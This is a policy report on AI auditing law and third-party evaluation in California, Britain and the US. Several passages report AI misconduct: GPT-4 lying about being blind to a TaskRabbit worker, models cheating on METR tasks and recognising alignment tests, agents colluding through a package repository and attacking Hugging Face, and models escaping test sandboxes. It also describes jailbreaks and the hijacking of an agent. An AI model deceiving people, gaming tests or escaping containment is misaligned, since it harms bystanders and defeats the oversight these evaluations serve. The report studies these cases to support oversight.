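Only one sentence remains of the original legal benefit. If someone claims in court that an AI system caused harm, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, describes the exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A bad audit would presumably be relevant too, so a company that suspects its model has serious faults might prefer not to have one, even though such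 models most need checking.

Like a regulatory market, SB 813 thus has private assessors, government approval and a way to withdraw that approval. It leaves out the outcomes set by the government and the duty of companies to buy the assessors' services. Without that duty, SB 813 can give careful companies a way to show that they are careful, but it can't do much about the others.

#### The auditor registry

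AB 1405 is stricter in one respect, because from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). These are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen would not necessarily count, so an organisation that only tests models might not have to register.

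According to Mondaq, an auditor must list its qualifications, its services and the laws it audits against, and describe its procedures, to register. Registration does not test the auditor's competence. The auditor must keep its reports for at least ten years. The report it gives the audited company must cover the results, the audit's limits, whether the company followed its own safety standards and how it could fix any deficiencies. Members of the public can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove it from the registry or refer it to the Attorney General.

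The independence rules bar auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or taking on an audit if they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. An audit firm also can't assign someone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but CalMatters' summary of the enacted law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

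Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements because the state already regulates them, although an accounting licence is little evidence that someone understands language models.

#### Critics of the two laws

Business groups opposed AB 1405. The Business Software Alliance (2025) wrote to the state Senate against it, and the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the market for AI audits "virtually non-existent", saying it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. That is a reasonable objection to making audits compulsory at once, but a weaker one to a registry, since somebody has to set standards for auditors before there can be a reliable market. The associations themselves wanted auditors to have certification, a duty of confidentiality and legal responsibility for misconduct.

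The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That would pay for a registry and some investigations, but not for a public body as large as the one Stein and colleagues describe.

Bauer-Kahan defended the laws by saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Under SB 813, however, a developer can still decide whether to have an outside assessment and choose who conducts it.

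#### Plans to make the scheme compulsory

Newsom seems to have soon thought the laws too slow and too weak. Nine days after signing them, he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems, in some cases undetected for months. He brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward to 1 May 2027 and ordered the registry to open by 1 December 2027. He also asked for advice on whether large developers should have to let IVOs work inside their laboratories, and whether IVOs should verify the safety reports that developers already file.

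The state published its answer in November 2026, with help from four outside experts. One was Gillian Hadfield, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations come much closer to the market that she and Clark described. The state would set baseline standards, and large developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training and release. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that was not independent or expert enough.

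The recommendations depart from the original idea in two ways. The state could order an immediate shutdown given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, without having to rely on private regulators. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, whereas Hadfield and Clark had let companies choose. Assignment would remove much of the reason to be lenient, but also some of the competition that was supposed to make private regulators cheaper and more inventive. They could still compete for the state's approval.

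The recommendations are not binding, and the legislature would have to pass them into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In June, two members of Congress circulated a draft bill under which a federal centre would license IVOs and large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year.

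## What government inquiries into AI assurance asked and concluded, 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, the British and American governments and two committees of the British Parliament investigated AI assurance, which is evidence, usually from audits, tests or certification, that gives others grounds to trust a claim about an AI system. They heard similar complaints about missing standards and a shortage of auditors. The British government tried to help a private assurance market grow, while the main American report recommended that federal agencies make some audits compulsory.

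### Britain plans an assurance market

The British work began at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) argues that people who have to rely on AI systems, including regulators, developers, executives and frontline staff, need to check that these systems work as expected and follow the rules, and to demonstrate this to others. They often lack the information to do so, or the specialist knowledge to use it.

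Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays. The hospital's managers need evidence from the supplier that the program works on patients like theirs. A radiologist needs to know when to distrust a result, and has no time to read a 200-page technical file. If the supplier built the program on another company's model, it needs evidence from that company. A regulator may want evidence from all of them.

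CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (December 2021) distinguishes two problems. The information problem is how to judge reliably whether a system is trustworthy. The communication problem is how to report the evidence at the right level for the person who has to decide. The roadmap proposes that independent firms, alongside public bodies, should solve both, as they already do for company accounts and product safety.

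In his foreword, Chris Philp, the technology minister, called assurance services a "market-based complement" to formal regulation. The CDEI wanted a thriving assurance industry within five years and thought it could be worth billions of pounds if it grew as the British cyber security industry had, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy. The comparison may be too hopeful, because companies buy cyber security partly to avoid losing money in a break-in, whereas a biased hiring program mostly harms the applicants.

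The roadmap described a market in 2021 with limited demand, which came mainly from companies worried about their reputations. The few services on offer mostly met developers' needs. Several bodies were writing AI standards, but often not the kind an auditor could measure a system against. In a survey, more than a fifth of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so cited unclear regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. Clearer laws might have helped these companies as much as a new assurance industry would.

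To create a working assurance market, the CDEI wanted regulators to turn their concerns into requirements that could be checked. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was already developing an auditing framework with tools for its own investigators, guidance for organisations and a toolkit for companies that wanted to audit themselves. The CDEI's roadmap also asked companies to open their systems to independent researchers, using the reporting of security flaws as a model.

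The CDEI's 2021 roadmap did not choose a way to check the auditors. The government could accredit firms, individual auditors or particular services, or back a chartered profession, but the CDEI thought it was too early to tell which would suit AI. A year later, the CDEI's *From Roadmap to Reality* (2022) still presented the assurance industry as a key part of "light-touch and pro-innovation" governance.

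### Regulators and Parliament want more powers

In April 2022 the four British regulators for competition, finance, communications and data protection published a joint discussion paper on auditing algorithms. They distinguished three methods. A governance audit reviews an organisation's procedures and documents, an empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs, and a technical audit examines its data and code. This classification sorts audits by how the auditor works, whereas the one Mökander and colleagues made a year later sorts them by whether the subject is a company, a model or a product.

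People who spoke to the regulators complained that auditors lacked clear standards, that academics and campaigners struggled to get access, and that people harmed by an algorithm had few ways to seek redress. The regulators suggested they might issue guidance and accredit auditors, among other steps, but the paper was a basis for discussion and did not commit them to any of these.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee went further in an inquiry it began in 2023 into how large language models would develop over the next one to three years and what the government should do about them. Its report of February 2024 recommended giving the main regulators standard powers to gather information and carry out technical, empirical and governance audits, with meaningful penalties for companies that broke the rules. A market of private auditors would not have supplied these powers.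 The committee also recommended compulsory safety tests for high-risk models.

During its inquiry into the governance of AI, which ended in May 2024, a House of Commons committee heard that the government's AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, and to be ready to legislate if existing regulators' powers proved inadequate. Naming a well-known company would put pressure on it, but would not let anyone test its model.

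### Washington asks 34 questions

On 13 April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a request for comment on AI accountability. The agency asked 34 questions, including what policies would support audits and certification, whether the law should require them, and what the federal government's role should be. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) set out the responses and the agency's conclusions.

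The NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and an employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals. Nearly half of these objected to the use of copyrighted works to train AI without consent, payment or credit, so the individuals' comments are a poor guide to public opinion on audits. About 175 came from organisations or their representatives. Of these, roughly 48% came from industry, 37% from advocacy groups and 15% from universities and other research bodies.

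The comments are a good record of what interested parties wanted, and their interests are often easy to see. The comments are weaker evidence of what works, since hardly anyone had audited a general-purpose model by then. Goodman's lessons from other industries come partly from a comparison of audit schemes by Raji and colleagues.

### Compulsory or voluntary audits

The organisations disagreed most about whether the law should require outside evaluation. Anthropic recommended compulsory adversarial testing before release. The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, wanted compulsory audits. The research centre GovAI wanted foundation model developers to commission outside audits of the model and the company, before and after release. The engineering association IEEE thought that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest".

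OpenAI preferred voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before release. It also supported licences for future models more capable than any that developers had shown to be safe. Under these proposals, voluntary commitments rather than licences would have covered the models OpenAI was then selling.

Trade associations mostly opposed compulsory outside audits. The Developers Alliance wanted companies to assess their own risks, and TechNet thought an audit requirement was premature. Databricks, a data and AI company, said the audit ecosystem was "not mature enough to support mandatory third-party audits". BSA, the software industry group that later opposed California's auditor registry, supported a legal duty to assess the impact of high-risk systems, but would have let companies do the assessments themselves. It also warned that companies forced to publish these assessments would look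 less hard for problems.

BSA had a point, because engineers may leave embarrassing doubts out of a report they know the public will read. But if the company keeps the report to itself, outsiders can't tell how hard it looked for problems. An independent auditor with confidential access would partly solve this, and Goodman likewise treats internal assessments as a starting point for independent ones.

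The accounting firm PwC suggested a milder requirement, similar to the "comply or explain" rules in company law. Companies would have to disclose any outside assurance they had obtained, or explain that they had done no accountability work. This might shame a large public company into hiring an auditor, which could bring PwC business, but a little-known start-up could simply say it had done no such work.

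Some critics of industry distrusted audits too. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, argued in a joint framework that rules based mainly on auditing, particularly by companies' own staff and contractors, tended to strengthen the largest firms, overburden small ones and undercut regulators. They wanted stricter rules instead, which would make companies prove that their products were not harmful. Engine, which represents start-ups and wanted fewer rules, had a related fear that compulsory certification or licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies.

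They also disagreed about cost. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of audits at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a group of certification specialists said it was modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both could be right, because a developer that spends many millions on training could easily afford an audit that might bankrupt a five-person firm that had adapted its model. Goodman lists ways to reduce the cost, such as common standards with extra modules for particular industries, and help with compliance from government or trade associations.

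### Who may call themselves an auditor

The American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for accountants, wanted AI auditors to be more like accountants, with professional licences, ethical standards and outside inspection of their work. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, wanted to make auditors liable for "false assurance of compliance". One group of AI policy experts wanted the government to help credential auditors. Another policy group wanted to require certification only for auditors of high-risk uses.

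Liability would make auditors more careful, but it would also affect what they agreed to examine. ForHumanity thought audit questions should be as close to yes-or-no as possible. An auditor can say yes or no to whether a company tested its hiring program for differences between men and women, but she would be unwise to accept legal liability for answering whether a new language model could help someone commit a crime that nobody has thought of yet. The Future Society, a think tank, made much the same point when it objected to placing absolute liability on auditors. It proposed that auditors share liability with developers and deployers.

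The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that companies would choose superficial auditors over rigorous ones. Data & Society, a research institute, suggested using other sources of funding for assurance.

Goodman accepted that certification could improve audits but warned that strict rules on competence and independence would disqualify many of the few people who could do the work and make the rest more expensive to hire. She thought that openness about an auditor's methods and aims might be the most important check on quality, whether or not the auditor was certified.

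Standards were less controversial, since nearly everyone wanted them, but outsiders find it hard to take part in writing them. Buying the technical standards that commenters cited would have cost more than $1,700, and only members of a standards body could read the draft of at least one. The main international bodies usually take about three years to develop a standard. Goodman also points out that many standards explain how to measure a risk without saying how much risk is acceptable, so an auditor can follow one and still have no basis for failing a system.

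### Access and liability

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, made the boldest request for access. It thought auditors should be able to simulate "the level of access that would be available to a malign actor" who had stolen the model, including the ability to fine-tune it. It suggested copying the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places teams inside the city's major banks. Leading AI developers began to admit outside teams about three years later.

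Stanford researchers who study foundation models recommended requiring access for researchers, perhaps in a sandbox, but with the developer's consent. A reluctant developer could therefore refuse. GovAI proposed a secure research API that would give more trusted people more access, as Bucknall and Trager also did that year. OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, said that letting auditors see the underlying data posed "significant and legitimate" risks to privacy, security and intellectual property. It favoured tools that let auditors get answers to specific questions without seeing the data.

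Researchers who test AI systems without permission also wanted legal protection. Several commenters proposed a safe harbor for research into AI risks, months before Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise one. Safe harbors for companies were less popular. Senator Dick Durbin urged the government to resist attempts to exempt AI developers, deployers and users from liability for the harm AI causes.

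Companies tended to place liability elsewhere in the supply chain. Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for every possible harm could hinder progress. Salesforce, which sells general AI tools to other businesses, stressed that its customers decide how to use them. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted laws that held developers, providers and users jointly responsible. Someone unlawfully rejected by a hiring program would probably favour joint responsibility, because she may be unable to find out whether the model or the employer's settings caused the rejection. Goodman notes that such people may not even know that an AI system was involved.

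### What the NTIA recommended

The NTIA published its report in March 2024 with eight recommendations. It concluded that future federal policy should not rely entirely on voluntary good practice, and that the government should require some measures in proportion to risk. On the main points in dispute it recommended the following:

- Independent evaluation. Federal agencies should require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems and classes of model, as needed. Some might need certification before release and further checks afterwards. Agencies could use their existing powers or might need new ones.
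- Standards for auditors. The government should work with interested parties on guidelines for audits and auditors, including certification. Until there are agreed standards, auditors should disclose their methods and how they judge their own independence.
- Access. The government should help researchers and evaluators to get suitable access, with protection for privacy, security and intellectual property. It should also provide test data, computing power and support for red teaming, and fund research into tools that make access safer.
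- Liability. Agencies should bring together lawyers, affected communities and others to advise on how existing law applies to AI and where it needs additions. The report did not say who should pay for which harms.

The other recommendations included better standard disclosures, such as model cards, and more federal staff with the right expertise. The government would also require its suppliers, contractors and grant recipients to manage AI responsibly. A central federal capacity could keep national registers of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. Raji and colleagues had proposed similar registers of incidents and audits in 2022.

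Goodman wanted every audit to test at least a company's claims about its system's performance and fitness for purpose, and about its internal processes and controls. Audits should also apply criteria independent of those claims, on matters such as preventing harm and data quality, because a company could otherwise pass by claiming very little.

The report would identify high-risk systems by where and how people use them, which works for a program that approves loans but not for a general-purpose language model with no fixed use. It mentions classes of model and the need for a central body able to deal with foundation models, but it gives no threshold at which such a model would need an audit.

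### Two responses to an immature market

Both the CDEI and Goodman found too few good auditors and too few standards. The British plan was to encourage demand, let firms compete to meet it and postpone deciding how to accredit them. Goodman agreed that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible, and allowed for delays. But she expected audit requirements to make the market mature faster, since more people would train as auditors if they could see that there would be jobs.

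The American argument seems stronger where the person who needs protection is not the customer. The hospital managers in the earlier example have good reasons to pay for evidence that an X-ray program works, so a voluntary market might serve them well. Job applicants have no such influence over an employer's choice of software, and the public has even less over a developer's decision to release a dangerous model. The CDEI itself found that demand came mostly from fear of bad publicity, which gives a company little reason to look for problems nobody else would notice.

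However, if the law requires audits before anyone knows how to do them well, companies will buy whatever satisfies the law. The first auditors to meet that demand may be those who ask the fewest questions, and they will then have a commercial interest in opposing higher standards. Gujarat had compulsory pollution audits for more than a decade before Duflo and colleagues measured how unreliable they were. A phased requirement would need somebody to check the early audits, which is a reason to consider the NTIA's proposed federal capacity and its audit requirement together, though Goodman says that policymakers can consider the recommendations separately.

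Critics of the report objected to the government pushing companies towards auditors. ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) quotes Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who did not want businesses to divert money from hiring AI developers to "hiring more auditors and lawyers". She preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt more easily to new risks. Voluntary frameworks do adapt more easily, but companies can also loosen them, as Anthropic did with its testing interval.

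### What Britain did next

In a study published in November 2024, the British government counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in the United Kingdom, 84 of which specialised in it. All 524 firms together employed more than 12,000 people and added about £1 billion to the economy. The government thought that contribution could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if it removed obstacles to growth.

These figures measured how much assurance people bought, not how good it was or whether any of the firms could test a frontier model. By them, the industry described in the roadmap existed two years ahead of schedule, though most of the firms were consultancies, software companies and others that sold assurance alongside something else. The same study found that many buyers did not understand the risks well enough to know what to ask for and had no easy way to judge the quality of a service.

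In September 2025 the government published a plan to improve the quality of third-party assurance. It would bring professional bodies and others together to write a voluntary code of ethics and work towards professional certification for individual auditors. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The plan began to answer the question the CDEI had left open in 2021, but it did not require AI developers to hire auditors. It also left out the Lords committee's proposals for compulsory safety tests and for regulators with powers to audit.

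### What happened to the American recommendations

The NTIA could advise other agencies but could not make them require audits. Its report built on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told the standards institute NIST to develop guidance on testing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, which removed much of the report's support inside the government.

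His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed mainly to remove regulatory obstacles, but it also called for better evaluation of AI systems, including guidelines for federal agencies, research into measurement and places to test systems safely. These measures resemble the NTIA's proposals for guidance and support, but the plan did not include the proposal that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems. The US AI Safety Institute, which Goodman had wanted Congress to fund, was kept but renamed CAISI, and its new mission put more weight on national security and American competitiveness.

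## Outside evaluations in practice, from GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

When the NTIA asked its questions about audits in April 2023, outsiders had already tested GPT-4 before its release. Over the next three and a half years, government institutes and small research groups tested many more models, nearly always by agreement with the developer. The arrangements differed in what the testers could see, how much they depended on the developer, what they could publish and whether they could delay a release.

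### The tests of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. The *GPT-4 System Card* reports that OpenAI worked with more than 50 experts, from fields that included chemistry, cyber security, nuclear risk, law and education. They tried to make the model misbehave and told OpenAI what they found. OpenAI then added safeguards and had people test the model again.

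OpenAI picked the experts for their earlier work on these risks. It admits that this favoured people with higher degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also admits that its selection probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, ran a narrower test of whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. It examined whether a copy on a rented computer, with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. ARC ran the model in a loop that let it execute code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment.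 Even so, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective overall at surviving and spreading on their own.

OpenAI had given ARC several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, and did not let ARC fine-tune any of them. The final version improved on some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI accepted that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to judge these abilities reliably, but released the model before this was done. ARC's result was therefore useful evidence about the early versions but rather weak evidence about the released one.

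The six months of testing that Anderljung and colleagues later cited as a minimum covers the whole period from August to the release in March. During that time, the outside experts tested early versions and precursors of the final model. OpenAI was still running its own attacks on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. ARC published its account three days after the release, and the system card doesn't mention any right for ARC to ask for a delay.

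### Promises made in 2023

A much larger group tested language models that August at DEF CON in Las Vegas. Participants had 50-minute turns with eight models and chose from a list of challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or to state a political falsehood. Together they produced more than 17,000 conversations, which the organisers analysed in a public report the following year.

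Outsiders designed the exercise and published the results, so it was more independent than most of what followed. But participants had only black-box access and 50 minutes, which is enough time to find a trick but not to establish how dangerous a model is. Most of the models were already in public use, so the exercise could not delay their release.

By September, 15 companies had signed voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, which called for outside red teaming. Each company could choose its own testers and set the terms of the testing, and companies faced no penalty under the commitments for breaking them.

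Britain had meanwhile set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million to have neutral third parties assess the risks. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, a group of governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help to test the next generation of models before and after release. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Public funding meant the institute didn't need developers' fees, but it still needed access to their models, and the agreement was not binding. Six months later the House of Commons committee heard that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release.

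### The government institutes

The American institute also relied on promises. In August 2024, OpenAI offered it early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In the same announcement, Altman repeated the company's pledge to devote at least 20% of its computing power to safety. Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had already said the company was not keeping it.

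The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released about a month earlier. They tested its skills in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers also bypassed its built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December.

Both institutes then changed their names and, to some extent, their purposes, after which neither was an obvious place to take a complaint about a hiring assistant. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June.

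The US institute had also tried to pass some of the testing to a private firm, choosing Scale AI in February 2025 as its first independent evaluator. Under the plan in Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, the two would design tests together, Scale would run them, and developers could decide whether to show the government the results, so they could withhold bad ones. Scale also sold training data to the companies whose models it would test, and Meta bought nearly half of Scale four months after the selection.

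The clearest evidence that government testing can improve a product comes from OpenAI. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and about half of the resulting attacks worked. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early, but it did this testing on the released version, so some customers had already been using the product with the flaws.

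AISI examined whether people could use ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the institute received unreleased prototypes, versions with some safeguards removed, and OpenAI's internal policies. It could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitoring models. The two sides met weekly, and AISI submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain a model. ARC had nothing like this in 2022. However, the public knows about AISI's arrangement mainly because OpenAI chose to describe it.

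OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that AISI later tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. AISI used OpenAI's coding tool to build the software that carried out the attack. In separate tests on simulated networks, AISI raised the amount of text a model could process in each attempt from 10 million tokens to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so a tester with a small budget could easily have greatly underestimated a model's abilities.

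### What private evaluators sign

Private evaluators have gained better access since 2023 too. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the testers of its o3 model and says that assessors received final launch candidates as well as early versions. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo have also been able to read the models' chain of thought.

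Reviewing a model's runs has changed what outside evaluators conclude. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model is expected to complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. METR first estimated a time horizon of about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Its staff then reviewed the runs and found that the model had cheated on some tasks. Not counting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

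Apollo put GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples and in none of the comparison cases. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model knows it is being tested.

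OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with such groups. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI says involves checking for confidentiality and accuracy. The confidential material includes the terms of the contract, the assessor's own work and everything an unreleased model produces. One extract exempts research on the publicly released version of the model.

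If an assessor finds two weeks before a launch that a model gives dangerous advice, the assessor can tell OpenAI at once but cannot warn the public without OpenAI's approval. After the launch, the assessor could repeat the test on the public version and publish the result under the exemption. Such terms allow outsiders to embarrass a developer after a release but make it hard to use publicity to delay one.

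OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. METR takes no money for risk assessments but accepts model access and free use. It can afford to turn down the money because donors and others support it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Charnock and colleagues found that testers may get a week or less before a release, but outsiders who review a developer's methods instead of testing the model sometimes get longer. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous someone else could make them. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that work, so OpenAI had outsiders review its methods over several weeks. It changed the procedure on their advice and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected.

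Some reviewers do publish unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. This public disagreement did not stop the two from working together, and METR reviewed Anthropic's next report that autumn. However, the May review appeared about three months after the report it criticised.

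### The investigation of OpenAI's July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software package repository, and about 1,200 agents came to use it this way. They soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove success, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. About 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

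METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the two OpenAI had first planned, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board.

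They also checked for missing evidence by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. This check is better than taking a company's word that it has handed over the relevant files.

Reading the files was harder because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers ran on. One agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR caught no deliberate lies from the agents but could not rule them out. OpenAI said that its own researchers, like METR's, had no access to the research model behind the other 95% of the attackers.

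The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned remedies would work. METR had argued in July that a full investigation should cover causes and remedies. It expected such an investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used, and limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from the cuts noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

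METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They were unusually frank in saying that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

### When a test causes the harm

The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own tests, but models also broke into the systems of real organisations during cyber evaluations involving outside evaluators. Misconfigured test environments had left the models connected to the internet. Tom's Guide reports that Claude models got out of test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations and later resumed them, and METR began to investigate.

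A realistic hacking test needs a capable model with few safeguards and a network that looks real, but these also make the test dangerous. Suspending the tests protects bystanders, but it leaves the developer as the only judge of its model's hacking skills in the meantime. It would be better to agree beforehand on who must check that the test environment is sealed and who can stop the test.

Evaluators are also targets. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's API keys and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes it lost nothing sensitive, but a group with access to several developers' unreleased models would be a more attractive target.

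### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. At the end of the month both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord. It included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, whose independence is open to question because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with the developer should do this job.

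Anthropic's agreement with METR in October was stronger. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees get access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Staff may discuss almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its own analysis. Anthropic cannot block it but can ask METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance.

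Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a news report in Arabic, adds that METR's team has desks, laptops and Anthropic's internal tools, and may say publicly that something has been cut. So far METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of the company's three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need approval to publish.

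Anthropic compared the arrangement to the observers who work inside large banks, a model ARC had recommended to the NTIA in 2023. But bank supervisors are there by law, and a bank can't remove them.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms vary a good deal; Zvi Mowshowitz collected them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
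|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a second study is not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
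| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish that only if it verifies the claim independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so the public might learn that something was missing but not what it was.

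Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that their access was nothing like an employee's, and that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI supports part of the criticism by stating in a footnote that METR's study is narrower than METR had proposed. Boise State Public Radio quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

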